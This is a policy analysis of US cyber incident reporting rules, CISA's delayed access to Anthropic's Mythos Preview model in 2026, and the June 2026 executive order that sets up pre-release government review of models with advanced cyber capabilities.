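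Under the playbook, a company that suffers an attack on an AI system, or finds a vulnerability in one, tells CISA what happened, when and how it noticed, and which models or systems are affected. It also shares any technical traces it has, such as the internet addresses the attacker used, and describes what it has done so far. JCDC members send this directly to the collaborative, and anyone else can use CISA's general reporting channels. The sender can attach a Traffic Light Protocol label, a standard color code for how widely the recipient may share the information.

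CISA's analysts then check the report and compare it with others they have received. Suppose a developer reports that intruders have stolen customers' login keys and are running its model at the customers' expense. The analysts might find the same internet addresses in reports from a hospital and a bank. They could then warn other likely victims, share the attackers' methods with JCDC partners, work with a software maker on a fix or publish an advisory. CISA can do all of this without special legal powers, but it depends on someone reporting the incident first.

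The exercises and the playbook both focus on attacks against AI systems, such as stealing model weights or tampering with training data. They are much less useful when a model is working normally and somebody is using it as a weapon, or when a company's own testers find a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused.

### Legal protection for companies that share

A company's lawyers may fear that anything it tells the government will be used against it in a lawsuit. Congress tried to remove that fear with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA), which protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats and defenses with the government or each other.

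The law was written to last ten years, and Congress has not agreed on a long-term replacement. The protections lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), so on December 5 companies had six days of protection left.

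The House has passed an extension of the sharing law through 2035, with a new definition of AI, in section 1706 of its annual defense bill. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed 50–46 in July. Another short extension looks more likely. Representative Joe Courtney said on December 5 that Congress would probably extend its stopgap funding law into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The last stopgap also extended the sharing law, and the next one may do the same.

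Companies could still report threats during a lapse, but their lawyers would have more reason to make them wait. In July, industry groups told House leaders that a lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws.

Even when it is in force, the sharing law protects only part of what an AI developer might want to disclose. A developer could tell CISA about a software flaw that its model had discovered, because such a flaw is ordinary cyber threat information. But the law would probably not protect a report that the model gave testers real help with growing a pathogen, because that danger is unrelated to computer security.

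### The reporting act and its unfinished rule

Once its rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require a covered company to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The company will also have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack itself was too minor to report.

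The act left CISA to define which companies must report and which incidents they must report. Under the rule that CISA proposed in April 2024, any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if it is too large to qualify as a small business in its industry. Smaller organizations would also have to report if they met a sector-specific test, such as running a hospital with at least 100 beds or a water system serving more than 3,300 people. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

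If a covered company ignores both CISA's request for information and the subpoena that follows, the Attorney General can go to court, where a judge may treat the refusal as contempt. The proposal gives companies a reason to cooperate earlier. If a company reports as required or answers the first request, it keeps its legal privileges, the public cannot obtain the report under freedom of information laws, and the act restricts how regulators can use it. A company that waits for the subpoena gets none of these protections, and CISA may pass its answers to prosecutors or regulators.

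None of this is in force yet. CISA missed the act's deadline of October 2025, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) noted, and then missed its own September 2026 target. It sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on October 1, and the rule was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The review can take up to 90 days, or until the end of December. The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, companies have no duty to report under the act that CISA could enforce with its subpoena power.

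The text of the final rule isn't public and could differ from the proposal. CISA held town halls in June 2026 at which many participants asked it to narrow the list of covered companies, often by dropping the size test. Several warned that the agency would get more trivial reports than it could handle, a reasonable worry given how many staff CISA has lost. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, found that officials promised no changes but repeatedly asked for exact wording and objective criteria. The three lawyers expect technical adjustments more than a rewrite.

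Meanwhile, since November 9, CISA's voluntary reporting form has used the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. If two victims describe their intrusions in the same terms, an analyst is more likely to see that one group attacked both.

### Whether the rule would cover an AI developer

The proposed rule would almost certainly cover every leading AI developer. According to CISA's *Covered Entity Fact Sheet*, it would apply to any organization that meets one of the sector-specific criteria, or that belongs to a critical infrastructure sector and is too big to be a small business. The 16 sectors include information technology, though not AI itself. The law firm Venable (2024) found that the size test would cover every software publisher with more than $47 million in revenue, far less than the leading developers earn. A developer might argue that it belongs in another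 industry category, such as scientific research, but it would probably be too big to count as a small business there too.

If CISA dropped the size test, whether an AI developer had to report would depend on what it sells and to whom. One of the sector-specific criteria covers any company that knowingly supplies information technology to the federal government. Another covers makers of software that runs with elevated privileges or has direct access to computing resources. That could include an AI agent that installs programs and changes settings on a user's computer, although the wording better fits operating systems and security tools. A developer that sold only a simple chatbot, and only to consumers, might not have to report.

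A covered developer would have to report only incidents that it experienced itself. For AI, this limit matters more than the size test, because a developer can know a lot about dangers to others without having an incident of its own.

### A water utility and a laboratory

A hypothetical utility supplies water to 40,000 people. An attacker with little training uses a commercial AI model to write malware, gets it into the utility's control system, and locks the operators out of the pumps for six hours. The utility is a covered entity because it serves more than 3,300 people.

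The event must also count as a cyber incident. Under the definition that the National Law Review quotes, it has to be one that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it. Malware in the control system clearly does so. Finally, the incident has to be substantial, which means that it causes at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
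- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

The six-hour lockout meets the tests for availability and disruption, and probably the one for safety. If the operators conclude at 9 a.m. on Monday that they are under attack, the utility must report the incident by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it pays a ransom at noon on Wednesday, it must report the payment by noon on Thursday, or it can cover both in a single report by 9 a.m. that day. It must then send CISA updates as it learns more, until it has dealt with the incident.

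The model's role in the attack doesn't affect any of these steps. The utility may never discover that a model was used, since malware written by a model can look like any other malware, so CISA could receive a prompt and complete report without learning that AI was involved. The model's developer may have the attacker's entire exchange with the model in its logs, but it would have no duty to report because nobody attacked the developer's own systems.

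Now suppose that testers at an AI company that is a covered entity find that its next model can write the same malware, and that the malware would work against hundreds of utilities. No cyber incident has occurred, because the testers have permission to run the experiment, their target is a copy of the control software on the company's own machines, and they have put nobody's systems in jeopardy. The four kinds of harm therefore don't need to be considered. The company could withhold the result without breaching the reporting act, although the finding might matter more to the country's water supply than the attack on one utility. It could tell the Commerce AI center under a voluntary testing agreement, if it has one.

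The table applies the proposed rule to these two cases and some variations on them.

| Event | Report to CISA required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided malware locks operators out of a water system serving 40,000 people | **Yes, from the utility** | A covered entity has suffered a substantial incident. |
| The same malware hits a system serving 2,000 people | **Probably not** | The system is below the population threshold and is likely to count as small. |
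| The larger utility blocks the malware before it runs | **No** | The malware has not actually jeopardized the system. |
| An intruder copies a leading developer's model weights | **Yes, from the developer** | The developer has suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality. |
| A developer discovers that a customer used its model to write the malware | **No, not from the developer** | The developer has suffered no incident itself. |
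| A developer's testers find that an unreleased model can write the malware | **No** | No incident has occurred. |

State laws place some separate reporting duties on developers, and the October 2026 federal guidance invites voluntary reports of control incidents. Neither changes what a company must report to CISA under the 2022 act.

### The attacks that reporting would need to catch

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described two recent AI-aided attacks in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November. The proposed rule would work quite differently for each.

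In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread hacking campaign. The attacker reportedly used login details stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. If the reporting rule had been in force, any covered victim that suffered serious harm would have had to tell CISA, and several similar reports might have revealed the campaign. Small organizations, and larger ones that suffered little harm, would not have had to report, so CISA would have learned about only some of the attacks.

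The June 2026 case would probably have produced no compulsory report. The attackers had set up AI agents to find new techniques in published security research, test them against different security products and report the results, with the aim of making malware that those products would miss. At that stage there was no victim to report anything. Staff at the companies whose AI models or servers the attackers were using were best placed to notice, but the reporting act does not require those companies to report a customer's behavior.

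GAO took both examples from industry reporting, and private companies are likely to remain the main source for cases like the June one even after the rule takes effect. Experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges for defenders. The assessment's 16 options for policymakers include better sharing of threat information.

Reports may also arrive too late to help other victims. GAO describes an emerging trend of AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. A group using such agents could hit many victims in the 72 hours that the first victim has to file a report. Congress could shorten the deadline, but companies often know little in the first hours of an attack, and the people writing the report may be the ones needed to stop the intruder. CISA's compromise is to accept an incomplete first report and require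 updates later. For the fastest attacks, a voluntary phone call in the first hour would probably help other victims more than a formal report on the third day.

### Two unfinished items from the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included two proposals relevant to incident reporting. One was the information sharing and analysis center for AI threats. Banks, electricity companies and water utilities already have such centers, which collect warnings about attacks from members and share them with the rest. Homeland Security was to work with the Commerce AI center on the new one. Their collaboration could have combined CISA's knowledge of attacks with the Commerce center's knowledge of what models can do.

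In early December 2026, more than sixteen months later, there was no public sign that the AI information-sharing center had opened. The government had created or promised other bodies and plans with overlapping purposes. CISA set up an alliance called ANCHOR-CI to improve information sharing with infrastructure companies, and administration officials said in February that they were developing an AI security collaboration framework, according to ExecutiveGov. But ANCHOR-CI covers infrastructure security in general and Treasury's Gold Eagle focuses on software flaws, so neither is an obvious place for an AI company to report that a customer has tried to use the company's model to attack a water utility.

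In its other proposal, the White House wanted CISA to add AI systems to the incident and vulnerability response playbooks that CISA wrote for civilian federal agencies in November 2021. These playbooks, which are separate from the January 2025 playbook for companies, set out the steps an agency should take after a break-in or the discovery of a serious software flaw. Under the same proposal, CISA would require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers and, where appropriate, the Commerce AI center.

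CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition. NIST's planned guidance on AI incidents may supply some of the missing steps. For now, a civilian agency whose AI system starts leaking data or acting strangely has to adapt procedures written a year before ChatGPT's release, which don't include a step for its security chief to call the Commerce AI center.

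## The response to Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them, mostly without human help. Officials knew about it beforehand because Anthropic had volunteered the information. CISA's planned reporting rule would not have required Anthropic to do so.

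### What Anthropic found and disclosed

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that it performs well across the board but is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

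One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

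Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. For many flaws that still had no fix, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing by itself, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

Anthropic then gave organizations access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would take about six months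 to catch up at finding bugs.

According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of Anthropic, said that people should take this warning seriously. Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, but later results support Sacks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

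### Who knew, and who had the model

About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. CNBC first reported the questioning, and Reuters relayed its report in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior officials, including some at CISA and the Commerce Department's AI center, and had offered to help the government evaluate the model.

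On April 7, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of the largest US banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) noted. Such a fast escalation would be hard to repeat in other sectors. A cabinet secretary can gather the heads of a few giant banks in an afternoon, but not those of the country's thousands of water utilities, many of which are tiny.

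Three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, and it was voluntary under either account.

By April 14 the Commerce AI center was testing the model's hacking ability, according to a Politico report described in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (Rajan, 2026). Staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings with the company. Other agencies were asking whether they could use the model, and the White House budget office replied that it was looking into this, according to *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026). On April 17 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,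 met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss government use of the model.

On April 19, Axios reported that NSA was already using Mythos Preview. How NSA was using it was unclear, although most organizations with access were scanning their own networks for flaws. NSA's parent, the Defense Department, was then trying to cut Anthropic off. It had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

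CISA had known about the model's capabilities since before the launch, but Axios reported later that month that the agency was not among the organizations with access to it.

### What CISA could not do without a copy

Anthropic had detected the capability and disclosed it. The Commerce AI center could use a copy of the model to check the company's claims and measure the extent of the capability. But CISA, not the center, runs programs that help utilities repair their systems, and CISA had received only a briefing.

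CISA's staff learned from the briefing that the danger existed, but they did not have the model and had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to share their findings. With access, they could have used it to test a particular program, such as the control software in a water plant, and seen which flaws it found and how easily it could exploit them. They could then have asked the software's maker for a fix and told utilities which equipment to protect first.

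The delay probably did little harm to users of common software. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a utility gets the update whether or not CISA has run the model. This reasoning does not extend to specialized industrial equipment. In Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks said that patching the technology that runs a cargo ship or a cell tower isn't as easy as a software update. Infrastructure security firms also did not appear to have a strong presence in the initial rollout. CISA would typically take a leading role in working out how such a model could help operators of this equipment.

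### Why CISA and other agencies had to wait

The Pentagon's designation did not legally prevent CISA from using the model. It kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, but the company could do business with the rest of the government while the court case continued. It was less clear what the White House would allow. Trump had posted that every federal agency should stop using Anthropic's products, but in late April his staff were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, Axios reported.

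Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, led the administration's response to the new models. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reported that several senior technology officials at other agencies complained that his office had told them almost nothing. One person described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. Another person familiar with the discussions, who was more sympathetic to Cairncross's office, said it had lobbied for wider access in some cases. In early May, Anthropic held its own briefings for agencies' chief information officers.

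The White House also tried to slow the spread of the model among private companies. In late April it told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). On June 2 Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The objection seems to have delayed the expansion without stopping it. Anthropic had good reason to listen, since it needed the White House's help to settle its dispute with the Pentagon.

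A reasonable argument for limiting the number of users is that attackers might gain access to the model through any of them. That argument is much weaker for CISA, which already handles sensitive information about unpatched flaws.

### CISA's access in June

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around June 10, about nine weeks after the announcement. That week, a White House official still described its access as "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Officials were considering whether CISA should use the model to scan civilian agencies' networks on their behalf. On June 17, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA had received the model about a week earlier, but that the National Cyber Director's office had not set clear rules for using it.

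The Commerce Department's June 12 export controls covered Mythos 5, a successor, but not Mythos Preview. By July 6, CISA was using Mythos to search government code for flaws, Satter reported in *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across the government, was doing the work. Two of Satter's sources said the team had already found a large number of vulnerabilities, though Reuters could not establish how serious they were or how much code the team had covered. Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* noted that a US official had also told the Associated Press in late June that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems.

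These results suggest that the wait left flaws undetected for longer than necessary. Many of the flaws that CISA found by July were probably already in the code in April, when its staff could have started looking. There is no public evidence that attackers used any of them in the meantime.

In June, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that AI would help with some security work but that nothing was "a magic wand" for fixing vulnerabilities. Agencies still need people to confirm that each reported flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and install the fix.

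### CISA's staff, budget and leadership

CISA had lost many of those people. The table compares its condition in spring 2026, from Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, with the latest figures. Most of the latest figures come from MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*, which covers a November 19 Senate hearing.

| | Spring 2026 | November 2026 |
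|---|---|---|
| Staff lost since early 2025 | About a third | Nearly 1,000 people, still about a third |
| Proposed budget cut for fiscal year 2027 | Up to $707 million | $385 million |
| Further jobs that the proposal would cut | Up to 766 | About 867 |
| Senate-confirmed director | None | None; nominee awaiting a vote |
| Hiring | Plan for more than 300 people | No commitment from the nominee to add staff |

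The later account gives a smaller budget cut but a larger job cut than the earlier one, which may be because they use different starting points. Neither version had become law by early December, when a stopgap measure was still funding the government.

Andersen announced the hiring plan to employees in the spring, for "mission critical" roles. Even if CISA fills every one, it will replace only about a third of the people it has lost. Axios also found that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. That vacancy would have mattered in April, when the agency needed someone senior to explain what the model meant for utilities and argue for access to it.

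CISA has not had a confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited more than a year. One senator reportedly blocked him over a canceled Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard, and the White House withdrew the nomination on April 27, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*. Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. An industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". According to one of Axios's sources, Andersen joined the White House's early calls with technology companies about the new models but had little influence on the process.

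On November 9 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analysis company Palantir. By then CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). At his hearing LoSapio promised to study the gaps the cuts had left and to ask for more money if the agency needed it (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also refused to call the January 6, 2021, riot at the Capitol an attack.

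Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold signals that a senator will object to a quick vote. Senate leaders can only get around it by using floor time, and CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* noted that dozens of other nominees are competing for the time left before Democrats take control in January. CISA will probably start 2027 with an acting director.

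### Whether the cuts weakened the response

Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, told Axios the agency should be helping to write the government's plan instead of waiting for orders. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but no longer had enough experienced people to do so. An industry source said companies now found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. CISA had run its 2024 exercises partly to solve that problem.

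Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that such meetings with chief executives usually achieve little unless agencies like CISA and NIST turn them into policy and talk to the people who operate the equipment.

Doubts about CISA predate the cuts, however. Axios noted that some experts had questioned how well the agency secured infrastructure even before 2025. CISA cannot give utilities orders, which lends that view some support. The administration argues that a smaller CISA can concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and LoSapio told senators that more money does not necessarily bring more security. But the proposed cuts would also reduce CISA's infrastructure protection work, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's argument.

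CISA's delay in getting Mythos Preview is fairly weak evidence against the cuts to its staff. Treasury was also negotiating for access in April, and technology officials across the government complained that the White House was blocking them, so a fully staffed CISA might have waited just as long. The former officials have a stronger case about the work that follows. When AI models find thousands of serious flaws, a small water utility needs someone to tell it which ones affect its equipment and which to fix first.

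CISA could still do some of this work after the cuts. At the November hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the agency had identified a threat to water systems in July and sent people to brief those at risk, including officials in her state, Michigan. She said the administration was proposing to cut the programs that provide these warnings.

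## The June 2026 executive order and how it divided the work

While CISA waited for a copy of Mythos Preview, White House officials were writing rules for later models. President Trump signed them as Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He gave CISA several jobs, most of them shared with Treasury or NSA, and gave the Commerce AI center almost none.

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model, but the signed order allows at most 30. David Sacks, who had helped persuade Trump to wait, dropped his opposition after that change, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported. In a post quoted in Federal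 News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could fit a 30-day review around their other pre-release work. He added that the order's lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days.

### The tasks in the order

Section 2 of the order deals with defending computer systems. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding operational directives and other guidance to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, expand federal programs that use AI for defense, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools. Those tools could include the most capable AI models, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. For hospitals and utilities, which CISA's directives do not bind, this part of the order is an offer of help.

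Treasury also had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with willing AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with CISA, NSA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the work of scanning software for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Without this coordination, 50 companies scanning the same open-source program with similar models would find many of the same flaws and might send the program's volunteer maintainers 50 versions of the same report.

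Treasury was an unusual choice to lead this work. It had played little part in AI policy before Mythos, as Horizon noted, but Secretary Bessent had since become one of the administration's most active voices on the subject. The Brennan Center argued that the department understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response. Treasury also did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

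Section 3 covers new models. Treasury, NSA and CISA had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult several other offices, including NIST, the parent agency of the Commerce AI center.

The NSA director decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other officials from the Department of War. NIST is not on this list. CISA therefore helps build the test and is consulted on each decision, while the Commerce AI center, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, can advise only on the test's design, through NIST.

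The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. It assigns "such a determination" to the director right after describing both setting the threshold and designating models, so the phrase could cover both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it that way and objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

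Under the same section, the agencies are to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

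### One model's path through the process

A hypothetical developer has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the controllers that run water pumps. The developer plans to release it to a dozen partners on March 31 and to the public in May.

In February the developer asks the government whether the model is covered. No agency can require the company to ask, so the company has to start the process itself. The order doesn't specify which office should handle the request. In September, sources told Axios that companies still didn't know how to engage the government or who would review their models.

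Government testers then run the model through the classified benchmark. Treasury, NSA and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, but the order does not specify whose staff run the tests. If the model scores above the threshold, the results go to the NSA director, who consults the other officials, including CISA's director, and designates the model as covered.

On March 1 the developer gives the government access. NSA could then test the model against military networks, and CISA could test it on the pump controllers. According to Axios, the framework calls for keeping such models in high-security environments, limiting which employees can use them and logging who does. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, although many accounts of the order loosely describe them as the 30 days before public release. In this example, officials would have at least two months before an ordinary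 attacker could use the model.

During March, the developer and the government agree on the partners. CISA might argue for including the company that makes the controllers, since few firms that secure infrastructure seemed to be in Anthropic's first round of access to Mythos Preview. But the order sets no criteria for a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some, in consultation with NSA and CISA.

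Testers can send the flaws they find to Treasury's clearinghouse, where engineers confirm and rank them. The manufacturer writes the fixes. CISA warns water utilities and can order any civilian agency that uses the controllers to install the fixes.

The partners get the model on March 31 if the developer still wants them to have it. By then, the testers may have found a way to shut off the pumps, and the manufacturer may need another six weeks to fix the flaw. The order has no procedure for this situation. Officials can ask for a delay, but the developer can refuse. Testing could also run past the 30 days, and the Brennan Center thought it was unclear what would happen then.

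That risk is realistic. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time AI companies gave them (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*). He wanted the framework to state how a company should act on a bad finding before it passes the model on.

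Some dangerous models would never enter the process. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Sacks wrote that officials intended to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", which would leave out routine updates. Companies also often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. Joe O'Brien of the same think tank urged NSA to include these internal models. The order lets a company ask about any model under development, but the 30-day period counts back from a planned release to partners, so it does not fit a model the company intends to keep for itself.

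### What the agencies had delivered by December 2026

The table sets the four main tasks against their deadlines.

| Task | Lead | Due | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives to protect civilian federal systems | CISA | July 2 | **Early.** CISA issued Directive 26-04 on June 10. |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | July 2 | **Apparently late.** The White House launched it on July 14. |
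| Classified benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | **Unknown.** Officials have not publicly confirmed that it is finished. |
| Voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | **On time, according to the White House.** Officials briefed companies on August 4 but did not publish the text. |

In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. It revised two earlier directives, including the November 2021 order on flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. If AI models find flaws faster than an agency's staff can install patches, an agency that patches in the wrong order will leave some of the most dangerous flaws open. CISA itself cited the growing number of known flaws and the shrinking time to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive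 on prioritizing security updates based on risk*.

The directive does not bind federal contractors. CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run or support agency systems, as the law firm Wiley explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA only encouraged everyone else to do something similar.

Directive 26-04 mostly serves the first of CISA's three purposes, defending civilian federal systems. There is less public evidence on the other two. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told a conference soon after the signing that CISA would give federal agencies access to some AI platforms within days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. No public evidence shows that a rural hospital or a small water utility has received a covered model through the order. A model alone might not help them much. Jam Kraprayoon, another researcher in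 Rosen and O'Brien's collection, warned that organizations with tight budgets and few security staff need tools built around their own work, and people to help install them.

The White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle, as a joint project of Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. In CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a senior official said that engineers from industry and government would sort the flaws and fix them together. The official would not name the companies taking part, but said they included "open-source software partners" and infrastructure companies. The order required only that the group exist by July 2, so Treasury may have formed it privately before then. Nobody has published figures on how many flaws the group has fixed, so it's too early to say whether it works.

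Secrecy makes progress on the benchmark hard to judge. On August 3 a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete but did not mention the benchmark, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The agencies may well have finished it without announcing it, because the order made the process classified. But the definition of a covered model that Axios reported the next day doesn't seem to be based on a measured threshold. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", and does not clearly define either term. One source told Axios in September that the government was basically trusting companies to know when they had built such a model.

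That approach might work for the few companies that officials already talk to every week. But a company that has just caught up with those companies, or that wants to avoid review, could reasonably conclude that its model isn't covered.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. At the August 4 meeting, officials showed companies the final version but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to this arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies, including smaller developers, still did not know what the framework contained, nor did outside researchers or allied governments.

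The framework leaves out open models, and officials said nothing in it should restrict such models after release. A government review of an open model before release could still be useful, because the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. Testers then see something close to the final product but have less time to influence it.

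The order does not classify the framework, so the administration chose to withhold it. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished, and no public version seems to have appeared since. Semafor's *View* offered a milder explanation, that the science of testing models is immature and the government doesn't have much of a method to hide. The review would mainly give officials a head start on new hacking skills, which they would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair defense of keeping test results secret, but it does less to justify hiding ordinary procedures, such as whom a company should contact and how the government will protect the company's model.

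### What NSPM-11 adds

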